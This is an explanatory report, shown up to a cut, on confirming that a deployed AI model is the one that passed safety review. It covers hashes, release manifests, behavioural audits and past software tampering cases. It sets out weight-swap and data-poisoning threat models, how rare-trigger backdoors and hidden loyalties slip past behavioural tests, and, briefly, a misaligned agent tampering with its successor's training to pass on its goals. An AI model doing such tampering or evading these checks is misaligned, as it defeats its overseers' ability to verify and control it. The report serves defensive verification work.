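# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the one that passed safety review

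## What it means for a deployed model to match the reviewed one

Verifying a deployed AI model means establishing that the model answering users' requests is the one that passed a safety review. Before releasing a large language model, a developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and tests the strength of its safeguards. The developer usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. Those tests cover one version of the model. Users then send requests to machines run by the developer or a hosting company, and receive text that doesn't identify the files that produced it.

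Security reports on ordinary software usually identify which version of a program they cover. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, observe that a notice of a security flaw lists the affected versions, and a firmware audit cites a value computed from the exact file, so anyone can check later whether they have the same program. The public name of a hosted AI model does not allow this check, because it routes a request to a service whose parts the provider can change without changing the name.

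### From checkpoint to answer

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training adjusts them in many small steps, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A late checkpoint becomes the candidate for release.

A mismatch can arise as early as the evaluation, because evaluators may test several checkpoints. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic states in the model's system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, yet it reports some dangerous-capability scores as the maximum over several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the maximum is a cautious way to estimate a danger, but the score may come from a snapshot other than the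 one users are served.

An authorized person then approves a checkpoint for release. If training continued after the tests, even briefly, or an engineer took the wrong file from storage, the approved checkpoint differs from the tested one.

Engineers rarely serve the approved checkpoint exactly as saved. They convert it to the format the serving software expects, split it across many processors, and often quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run. Each of these steps produces new files. Production machines load those files, and anyone who can write to the storage or edit the loading script can make the machines load different ones. During a staged rollout, a provider may also serve two versions under one name.

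The weights do not produce an answer by themselves. Around them sits the serving stack, meaning everything else that affects the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a checklist of what to record before a test:

- the exact checkpoint, along with the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes) and the template that wraps a user's message
- the inference engine, its version, its numerical precision and its handling of batches of requests
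- the decoding settings, which govern how the software picks each next piece of text.

According to the checklist, even a complete record does not guarantee an identical replay. A commercial service also adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), filters for misuse, document retrieval, and a router that selects which model handles a request. Changing any of these can change the answer even if the model's weights stay the same.

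The deployed system can stop matching the reviewed one in two ways. A swap replaces the approved weights with other weights. A silent modification changes the approved weights or the serving stack without record or review. Abraham and Bucknall use the similar term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A silent update is not always a silent modification, because a developer may log and review a change, such as a new misuse filter, without telling the public.

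### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so two people with copies of a multi-terabyte model can check whether the copies match by comparing one line of characters. This check is only as reliable as the recorded hash, because an intruder who can replace both the weights and the recorded hash can make them match.

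A digital signature addresses that weakness. In the procedure NVIDIA describes for AI models, the developer signs the model with a private key, which it keeps secret. The recipient checks the signed model against a public certificate and treats the model as untrusted if the check fails. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for substituted weights, so security depends partly on guarding the key rather than the files.

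### Three senses of "match"

In the strictest sense, a deployed model matches the reviewed one when their weight files are identical byte for byte. The files match when $h(W') = h(W)$, where $W$ is the approved weight files, $W'$ is the served ones and $h$ is the hash function. The check is quick and its result is hard to dispute, but it fails after any conversion, even a change of file format that preserves every number.

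In a looser sense, a deployed model matches the reviewed one if it is a converted version and the developer has approved the conversion. The served files satisfy $W' = C(W)$, where $W$ is the approved checkpoint and $C$ is a recorded procedure, and the serving stack runs them with approved settings. If $C$ is deterministic, an auditor can rerun it on the approved checkpoint and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the served files. A change of format preserves the model's computation, but quantisation rounds the weights, so the served model computes only something close to what the reviewers tested. The size of the difference has to be measured, and outsiders often lack even basic facts about how a model is served. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model.

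The loosest sense is behavioural. Two models match if no statistical test in use can tell their answers apart. *CertClaim* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. Let $P_{M,g}$ be the distribution of answers from model $M$ in configuration $g$. The auditor sends a set of prompts to the claimed model $M_c$ in a reference configuration $g_0$, sends the same prompts to the service, and tests the hypothesis

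$$H_0: P_S = P_{M_c,g_0}$$

where $P_S$ is the distribution of the service's answers. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would plausibly allow (a p-value at or below a chosen threshold $\alpha$), the auditor concludes that the service is not running the claimed model. This reasoning presumes a configuration that never changes. A provider that alters $g$ with full authorisation may shift the answers enough to fail the test with the right weights loaded. Passing is weaker evidence than a matching hash, too. A hash fixes the file by construction, whereas Ristea and Mavroudis describe a behavioural match as an inference whose confidence grows with the number of prompts.

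A deployed model can match the reviewed one in one of these senses but not in another. If someone flips the lowest bit of one weight in a model with a trillion weights, each stored in a common 16-bit format, the hash of the two-terabyte model changes, but the weight itself changes by less than one per cent. The model multiplies that weight by some input and adds the product to thousands of others, so the change will usually vanish in the total, and a user might never see a different answer.

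Suppose someone fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) so that it misbehaves only on a kind of request that makes up one in a million ordinary requests. An auditor who sends 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary requests has about a one per cent chance of including even one of that kind. The model's hash changes, but it would also change if a single harmless bit were flipped, so the auditor can't tell from the hash whether an alteration matters.

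| Change | Identical bytes? | Authorised conversion? | Statistical test of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-order bit flipped in one weight | No | No | Almost certainly passes |
| Recorded change of file format | No | Yes | Passes |
| Recorded quantisation | No | Yes | Depends on the precision lost |
| Fine-tune with a rare trigger | No | No | Probably passes |
| New system prompt, same weights | Yes | For the weights only | May fail |

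A developer that converts its models can most practically verify them by checking the bytes before and after each conversion and keeping a record of the conversion. Behavioural tests are mainly useful for people who cannot access the files, and for finding faults in the serving stack that a hash of the weights would not reveal.

### The weight-swap threat

Most mismatches probably have ordinary causes. Ristea and Mavroudis take routine maintenance as their baseline and treat deliberate concealment as a further case. But deliberate substitution is the harder test of any verification scheme, and a check that catches only accidents would be of little use against it.

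*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the fullest account of that threat. It describes a "model swap attack", in which an adversary trains a compromised model separately and then substitutes its weights for the legitimate ones. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct tampering with weights, because it tends to leave traces. Setting weights to zero leaves zeros in the file, and adding random noise raises the model's error sharply above the figures developers log for each checkpoint. A separately trained model need not show either sign, and the adversary can run it through familiar tests before the swap.

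A swap requires write access to the developer's systems. An insider, an intruder such as a foreign intelligence service, or a misaligned AI agent (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could have that access. The report names these actors for attacks on AI integrity in general, not for swaps in particular. It rates nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. According to the report, current AI models probably cannot carry out such attacks but may be able to in the near future. For example, an agent could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Hashing the weights alone would not detect another attack the report mentions, in which the system prompt is swapped for one containing the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour already in the weights.

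Banerjee and Aarne make three proposals against swaps.

1. **Periodic comparison with reference hashes.** The developer checks at intervals that the served weights still match, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces, since an intruder who controls the serving software could make it report whatever hash the checker expects. If the developer converts the weights, it needs a reference hash for the converted files as well.
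2. **Multi-party authorisation.** No single person can put a model into production.
3. **Independent verification before deployment.** Someone other than the person deploying the model confirms that it matches an authorised checkpoint. Logs record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommended hashing the weights immediately after training and keeping the hash in several safe places, so that an attacker would have to alter every copy. Hashing earlier would not provide a stable reference, because the weights change constantly during training.

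These recommendations have no record of trials behind them, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the security measures they list slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Davidson and colleagues consider insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat. Executives can often override security controls, and a rule that two people must approve a release gives little protection if one of them can fire the other.

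Although Banerjee and Aarne worry about swaps, they consider poisoned training data the more important route of attack. An outsider can plant malicious text in public sources and wait for a developer to collect it, without breaking in. The two cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The outsider cannot be sure that the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect, but an insider who poisons the smaller datasets used late in training can target the model's behavior more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne rank swaps lower partly because checksums and signed checkpoints are a known countermeasure. That is a good reason to put research effort into poisoning, but a developer is still exposed to swaps if it has never compared the deployed model with the reviewed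 one.

### Identity is not safety

Poisoning also exposes the central limit of verification. If a model is poisoned during training, reviewers approve and hash the compromised checkpoint. Every later comparison then succeeds, because the served model is exactly the one they reviewed.

Ristea and Mavroudis split the claim that a system has some property $P$ into two assertions. The first is that evaluators examined some configuration and found $P$, and the second is that the system people now reach under that name is the same configuration. Matching bears only on the second. The reviewers may have asked the wrong questions or missed a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have hidden allegiances that tests of the models' answers do not detect.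 A mismatch does not show that the served model is dangerous, since it may be a repaired version that is safer than the one reviewed.

It is still worth establishing that the deployed model is the reviewed one, because otherwise no one can tell whether even a sound review applies to it. Being able to identify models also helps when a review was poor, because a developer that discovers a fault in one checkpoint can then find out which machines are running it.

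### Who wants proof, and what they can see

The developer's own staff are best placed to check that the deployed model matches the reviewed one, because in principle they can read the weight files, conversion records and deployment logs, and compute hashes themselves. But companies restrict such access for fear of theft, and the restrictions can extend to the people whose job is to check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* warns that denying internal auditors technical information eliminates assurance about the model itself. Without that information, auditors can judge whether the controls look well designed but not whether they work.

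An outside evaluator often gets access to a model before release through an interface that returns little besides answers, and must later decide whether the public version is the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that depend largely on access. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with the system, take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the next level, they build statistical signatures of the models they audit and use them to check that the deployed models match, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors inspect weights and deployment settings alongside hardware attestation, a statement signed by the processor about what a machine is running, only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judged the top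 two levels not yet feasible in January 2026. They estimated that an engagement would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, and stressed that these figures were highly uncertain.

The public sees a model's name, some documentation and its answers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers that offer access to their own models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the served model was the one in the safety documents. A dated version label on a response is still only the provider's own claim. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies and also found no complete public link between the evaluated model and the one being served.

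OpenAI has offered somewhat more detail in a field called `system_fingerprint`, which accompanies some responses and is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of the field across six model names over two months, keeping the prompt and settings constant. They found between 37 and 223 different values for each name, and no value made up more than 18.8 per cent of a name's readings. Because OpenAI does not publish the field's precise meaning, an outsider cannot tell whether this variation reflects a change in the weights, and so cannot use the field to confirm that they stayed the same.

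The hosting company Replicate comes closest to what an outsider would want, because it identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can note the hash during a test and request that version again later, but must still trust Replicate to load the files that the hash identifies.

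## Past cases of software changed between review and release

People have repeatedly altered ordinary software after it was reviewed and before users ran it. Five well-documented cases range from a lottery fraud that began in 2005 to the compromise of an AI package in March 2026. They differ in where the change was made and who noticed it.

### The Tipton lottery fraud, 2005–2011

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built computers that American state lotteries used to draw winning numbers. He also wrote much of their software. The association sent the software to an outside firm for verification before a lottery used the machines.

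The program was supposed to use a Geiger counter reading as the starting number (the seed) for computing the winning numbers. As Forgrave describes in *The man who cracked the lottery*, Tipton's version switched to a predictable seed if the draw took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. For one Iowa game, this cut the possible results from nearly 11 million to a few hundred. Tipton found them by setting a test computer's clock to the date of the coming draw and running the program repeatedly.

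Court records indicate that the outside firm never examined the altered file. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, Wisconsin state investigator Freymiller (2016) reports that a consultant compared the altered file from Wisconsin's machines with the original that the association would have submitted and found that they were different. An Iowa affidavit quoted in *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say* also places the change after a security firm's audit, but it relies on the same examination of the Wisconsin machines.

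The complaint also includes a second-hand account, from an accomplice, that Tipton got the file past an outside auditor by compiling the program on camera while the auditor watched online, then substituting his own file with the same size and checksum. The accomplice was talking to prosecutors under an agreement, and the complaint does not specify what kind of checksum he meant. His account is plausible if it was a simple checksum meant to catch accidental damage, because a programmer can match one by adjusting a few spare bytes. No one has a practical way to do that with a modern cryptographic hash.

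Tipton's lottery fraud began with a Colorado draw in November 2005, and investigators did not find the code until January 2016. Officials became suspicious when the claimant of a $16.5 million prize would not say who had bought the ticket, and in 2014 former colleagues recognised Tipton's voice in a petrol station's video of the purchase. Iowa had wiped its machines by then, but Wisconsin still had its own in storage, according to the magazine Artful Living. A consultant recreated the conditions of the suspect draws on Wisconsin's machines and got the winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2017) reported that he admitted manipulating the software.

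Someone other than Tipton could have exposed the change at any time by comparing a cryptographic hash of the installed file with that of the verified one. Watching the draw results would hardly have helped. The complaint identifies four affected draws among the about 300 Megabucks draws that Wisconsin held between December 2007 and December 2010.

### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks, and its customers included much of the US government. The company's developers wrote and reviewed Orion's source code, and a build server then compiled it into the product that customers installed. Intruders altered the software on the build server, after the developers had reviewed the source code.

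CrowdStrike, a security company that helped to investigate, outlines the method in its analysis *SUNSPOT*. A hidden program waited until the server began compiling Orion, then replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, a concealed way into the customer's system. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the program put the original file back when the compiler had finished. A developer who opened the source code before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong. The intruders also took care that their change did not make builds fail, because a failed build might have prompted someone to look.

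SolarWinds then signed the product and sent it out as a normal update. The signature was genuine, so customers who checked it could confirm that SolarWinds had issued the file, but not that the file came from the reviewed source.

The intruders rehearsed their attack on SolarWinds' Orion software. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an October 2019 update already contained their test code, and that they were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. According to Vumetric's *SolarWinds malware was sneaked out of the firm's Orion build environment* (2021), they later removed their tool from the build server, and nobody realised it had been there for another six months. The backdoor therefore went unrecognised for most of 2020. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later acknowledged two customer support enquiries that, in hindsight, seem to have concerned the attack. Secure Blink's *Sunspot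 an injective attempt to execute a manual supply chain attack* credits two outside security companies, FireEye and Volexity, with identifying the intruders.

The check best suited to this attack is a *reproducible build*. Two parties compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the hashes of the results. If $S$ is the reviewed source, $B_1$ the vendor's build and $B_2$ the independent one, they test whether

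$$h(B_1(S)) = h(B_2(S))$$

A change made on only one of the build machines produces a mismatch between their outputs. But compilers often write the time, folder names or other incidental details into their output, so two builds can differ even when neither has been tampered with. Engineers have to remove every such source of variation, which is laborious, before they can treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

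The second machine must also be out of the intruders' reach. If SolarWinds had run both builds on servers carrying the hidden program, the hashes would have matched. Orion's source code was private, so customers could not have made the second build, and SolarWinds or an auditor with access to the code would have had to do it.

### xz Utils, 2024

xz Utils is a free compression package included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Anyone can read its source code in a public repository. Linux distributors, however, often build such packages from a release archive that one of the project's maintainers assembles, and in early 2024 the archives did not match the repository.

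An engineer found the xz backdoor by accident. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that over several weeks he had noticed remote logins on a Debian Linux system using too much processor time, and errors from a memory-checking tool. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* puts the login slowdown at half a second. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to xz itself.

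One part of the xz backdoor, including a line in a build script, was only in the release archives. According to Freund's report on the oss-sec mailing list, the line was missing from the original version of that script, and the xz repository didn't use the script at all. The repository did contain other parts of the backdoor.

The signatures were again genuine. The project's other maintainer, Larhzu (2024), stated that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had created and signed both bad archives, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Jia Tan was authorized to create and sign releases. The bad versions briefly reached Debian and Fedora, but distributors withdrew them before many people had installed them.

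A distributor could have found the added line by generating its own archive from the repository and comparing it with the published one. However, release archives often contain automatically generated scripts that the repository lacks, so a malicious line can hide among legitimate differences. Rebuilding the program from the published archive would not have exposed the backdoor, since every honest builder would have compiled it too and obtained the same hash. AI developers face a similar risk if reviewers test a checkpoint in one format while the deployment team works from a separately packaged copy. Rebuilding the served files from that copy would show that they came from it, but not that it matches the checkpoint the reviewers tested.

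### Grok's system prompt, 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making false claims about crimes against white South Africans in replies on a variety of topics. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, circumventing its review process for prompt changes. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation.

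By xAI's account, the weights never changed, so a hash of the weight files would have matched before, during and after the incident. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, users noticed the odd replies almost at once, the chatbot appeared to behave normally by the next day, and xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how. No outsider has been able to test xAI's account, and the company had an interest in blaming one employee.

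It was also the second time in about three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change, after an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI expected staff to have prompts reviewed, but its servers would load a new prompt even if nobody had reviewed it. Software can enforce such a rule. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, for instance, checks for a recorded approval before a program runs on the company's machines. The prompt would also need an entry in the *release manifest*, the list of all files and settings in an approved release, each with its hash. The servers could then reject any prompt whose hash was not listed.

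After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can read the published text and see when it changes, but they can't confirm that the servers use it. Someone able to bypass review could presumably change the live prompt without changing the published one.

### LiteLLM, 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used Python package that passes an application's requests to language models from many providers, which makes it part of the serving stack. Most users install it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, PyPI offered two versions that LiteLLM's maintainers had not made.

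LiteLLM's maintainers report in *Security Update* (2026) that the source code on GitHub was not compromised. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to bypass the normal release process and upload altered packages directly to PyPI. The maintainers believe the theft began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically as part of their release process. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), posted to a security mailing list that day, made the same connection.

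The altered packages collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. Just installing one of the two versions triggered this, as Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. The maintainers describe no tampering with models' answers, but because the package forwards requests to models, an attacker with the same access could have changed the answers or sent some requests to a different model.

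Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes and Willison says a few hours, while the maintainers' advice to users covers installations over a period of more than five hours. The attack was discovered quickly because a bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026), the theft might otherwise have continued unnoticed. Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) describes how Callum McMahon confirmed the attack with help from Anthropic's Claude and then reported it to PyPI.

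Some users were protected because they ran LiteLLM from a ready-made image, which the maintainers also distribute and which bundles the program with everything it needs. The image specified the exact version of each component, so it never picked up the new packages. Users who fix a version number still rely on the registry to supply the right file under that number. *Hash-pinning* removes that reliance because the installer accepts only a file whose hash was fixed in advance.

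The maintainers later compared 40 earlier packages and images with their source code, and all of them matched. Running the same comparison automatically on each new upload would have exposed the two bad versions within minutes. The maintainers have since begun signing their images.

### Which checks would have worked

The table compares the five cases against five checks. A public log here means a permanent public record of each release and its hash, similar to Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites.

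| Case | Signature | Reproducible build | Two-person approval | Public log | Behavioural monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipton | Yes, if the outside firm signed the verified file and lottery staff checked it | Yes, if compared with the installed file | Only if the second person checked the installed file | Only if someone compared the installed file with the entry | Very unlikely; few draws affected |
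| SolarWinds | No; the vendor signed the altered product | Yes, with a second machine the intruders did not control | No; the source looked clean | No; it would have listed the altered product | Missed at first |
| xz Utils | No; an authorised maintainer signed | Yes, if it started from the repository | Only if the second person generated the archive independently | No; it would have listed the bad archive | Yes, after some weeks |
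| Grok | Yes, if servers refused unsigned prompts | Does not apply | Yes, if software enforced it | Only if servers loaded nothing but logged prompts | Yes, within a day |
| LiteLLM | Yes, if the thief did not also have the signing key | Yes, if compared with the public source | Yes, if the registry required it | Yes, if the maintainers watched for releases they had not made | Yes, within hours |

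Signatures help least in the SolarWinds and xz Utils cases, where the company or person entitled to sign the software signed the altered version. Comparison with an independently produced copy helps most, but someone has to make the comparison in every case, and in the Tipton case it had to be someone other than Tipton. A public log helps mostly by giving people a fixed record to compare against.

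In all five cases, something other than a release check first exposed the change, such as Tipton buying a ticket in front of a camera, a slow login, or a thief's programming error. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how often such changes happen or what share people catch.

### What does not carry over to model weights

In these software cases, investigators could read the altered code once they had the right file. An expert translated part of Tipton's alteration into 21 lines of plain notation, including its conditions and dates. OSV's advisory on LiteLLM, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), links to specific lines in the altered packages. Model weights cannot be read this way. Fine-tuning can change billions of numbers by small amounts, and a list of the differences does not show what the model will now do, or on which inputs.

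Reproducible builds apply only partly to AI models. The equivalent of compiling from source would be repeating the training, which for a leading model would cost about as much as the first time. The new weights would probably still differ, because parallel processors may add numbers in varying order and round them differently, and these small discrepancies grow over a long run. Even an exact copy would be of limited use, since reviewers can't predict a model's behavior by reading its training data and code. Verification therefore has to start from the approved checkpoint. A second team can then rerun the conversion steps, which are much shorter than training.

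A swapped model is also less likely to be discovered by accident, as the attacks on xz Utils and LiteLLM were. Both attacks added code that used processor time or crashed the machine. A model with the same architecture as the approved one performs the same calculations on different numbers, so it takes about as long to produce each word and uses the same amount of memory. Engineers monitoring the speed and stability of their servers would see nothing to investigate. Users might notice strange answers, as they did with Grok, but that change affected replies on many unrelated subjects. A model altered to misbehave only on a rare kind of request would resemble Tipton's machines, which drew random numbers correctly on almost every night of the year.

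## Recording exactly which model was evaluated

An auditor can compare a deployed model only with what the reviewers recorded. Suppose the reviewers tested a hypothetical model, Heron 2, and their report identifies it only by name. An auditor who hashes the files on the production machines a year later will have no recorded hashes to compare them with, and any files the developer serves as Heron 2 will fit the report's description.

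Developers sometimes reuse model names. OpenAI announced a model called o3 in December 2024, said in February 2025 that it would not release o3 separately, and then released a model called o3 in April. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project counts two different o3s. Dated version names are more precise. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company gives a changed model a new name in its API, the interface through which programs send requests, with the exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. His statement is about the model itself, so a new filter or system prompt might not bring a new name.

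A model name can be ambiguous even within one document. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, but the methods section describes it as having none. Presumably vetted customers get Mythos 5.1 with the permissive safeguards, and evaluators mostly tested it without any.

### What a release manifest contains

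A release manifest replaces the name with a list of hashes and settings. A short one for Heron 2 might look like this, with each hash cut to its first four characters:

```
name:            heron-2-general
built from:      checkpoint 7b10
weights:         part-1 9f2c, part-2 41d7 (16-bit)
tokenizer:       c05a
configuration:   e88b
chat template:   12f4
adapters:        none
system prompt:   a6d3
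classifiers:     cyber-filter 5e91, blocks at 0.80
                 bio-filter d27c, blocks at 0.65
sampling:        temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95
inference code:  image 3ba8
```

Large models are split across many weight files, and the manifest needs a hash for each. The tokenizer turns each piece of text into a number, so if the served tokenizer numbers some pieces differently, the model receives different input from the same message. The configuration file specifies the model's dimensions and how the model tracks word order, and engineers can edit this file to allow longer conversations without changing the weights. The chat template is often a small program, and someone could make it add an instruction whenever a message contains a certain word.

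Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving the original files intact. In the common low-rank kind, the software computes with

$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + BA$$

where $W$ is an original table of weights and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 16, the adapter adds about 262,000 numbers to the table's 67 million, or 0.4 per cent. The hash of $W$ stays the same. The manifest should therefore state "none" when there are no adapters, so that a server can reject any that appear.

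System prompts often include the current date, which would change the hash every day. The developer can hash the text with a blank for the date and record the rule for filling it in. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers, and their behaviour depends on a threshold as well as their weights. Raising the cyber filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 would let far more requests through with the same classifier file. The manifest should therefore record the threshold, what happens when a classifier triggers, and which customers are exempt.

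The sampling line records the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is, and top-p, which controls how many unlikely pieces the software rules out. The last line gives the hash of the software image that contains the inference code. A commercial service would need further lines for its router and any tools the model can use, because a manifest doesn't protect against changes to components it omits.

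The hash of the whole manifest, $m = h(M)$, then serves as the release's identifier. A change to any listed file or setting therefore changes $m$ too. The software that writes the manifest has to use a fixed order and layout, since even an extra space would produce a new identifier. The developer signs the finished manifest, and evaluators cite $m$ in a separate record:

```
manifest tested: f4e6
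test:            cyber-range v3, tasks 60c9, scoring code b17d
run:             12 August 2026, outside evaluator
result:          4 of 50 attempts succeeded
```

The results can't go in the manifest, because adding them would change the hash they cite. The record needs to include the scoring code because a score can change while the model stays the same. When the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", the score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

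The machine that runs the test should compute the hashes as it loads the files. If an employee copies the hashes from a release document afterwards, the record shows only what the employee believed was running. An outside evaluator who reaches the model through an API can't compute the hashes and has to accept the developer's value of $m$, unless the test runs on hardware that can attest to what it loaded. An unverified value is still useful. If the developer supplies it before seeing the results, it can't later attribute the results to a different release without contradicting itself.

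The Mythos 5.1 card shows how evaluators currently identify the model they tested. In it, Anthropic reproduces a statement from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, with "Mythos 5.1" in square brackets throughout. The brackets suggest that someone replaced another name, perhaps a working title used before release. The substitution is probably correct, but readers have to trust that it is.

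### When the tested and released versions differed

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. His announcement, which Willison reproduces, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second. After LMArena tested the downloadable version, The Decoder found it in 32nd place but cautioned that the models' scores often differed only slightly.

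Meta's LMArena entry did not indicate that its score belonged to a different model from the one readers could download. The entry's name did include "Experimental", though, and the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and changed its policies.

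Testers had also noticed that Maverick performed worse on other platforms than on LMArena. The Decoder reported that Al-Dahle attributed the variable quality to hosting services that were still stabilising their software, and that he denied Meta had trained its models on test questions. Different weights and faulty inference code could each lower a score, and testers who knew only the name "Maverick" could not tell the two causes apart. Manifests would have shown at once that the weights differed, and testers could then have looked for serving faults by comparing services that ran the same weights.

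Some evaluators of Claude Mythos Preview tested a weaker version than the one Anthropic released to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. They had used an early internal checkpoint, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that the April release was seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). The early checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5, which led some commentators to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI doesn't think they were wrong about the version they were discussing. It also attributes part of the confusion to benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both already near the maximum score.

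METR tested an early version too. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a public list of how long a task each model can complete, measured in human working time. The entry added on 8 May 2026 reads "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". Readers can see from the label that the measurement may not apply to the release, but the label doesn't identify the checkpoint, so an outsider can't tell from it whether METR and the cybersecurity evaluators tested the same one.

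Maverick's score measured popularity with users, and relying on it would have harmed few people. The Mythos Preview case matters more for safety reviews, because testing an early checkpoint can make a dangerous capability look weaker than it is in the model people eventually use.

### The case for testing early checkpoints

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that developers often run safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the models they release. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, OpenAI gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models.

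Testing before the final checkpoint gives evaluators more time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model. Its staff must first learn how the model behaves and adjust the software that gives it tools, and afterwards they must review runs in which it may have cheated. For Mythos 5.1, METR had API access for ten business days. Studies with human experts take longer to arrange. If every test had to wait for the final checkpoint, the developer would have to delay the release or give evaluators less time.

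Early tests also let the developer fix the problems that evaluators find. If a model readily helps with a cyberattack, engineers can train it further, but this produces a new checkpoint, and the developer never releases the one that was tested. A rule that only tests of the final checkpoint count would discourage developers from looking for problems early, when they are easy to fix.

Evaluators sometimes need a version that the developer never intends to release. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may score poorly on a weapons test because it refuses, even if it has the knowledge to answer. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, without the harmlessness safeguards, for much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, but notes that the model's poor calibration in open-ended scientific reasoning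 may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. If so, testers could underestimate the released model.

The card is also inconsistent about which snapshot Anthropic tested. A summary states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but the detailed account that follows says that expert testing and several automated scores used the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Perhaps the summary refers only to the evaluations behind the final decision. An identifier beside each score would have shown which snapshot produced it.

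### The same weights in different products

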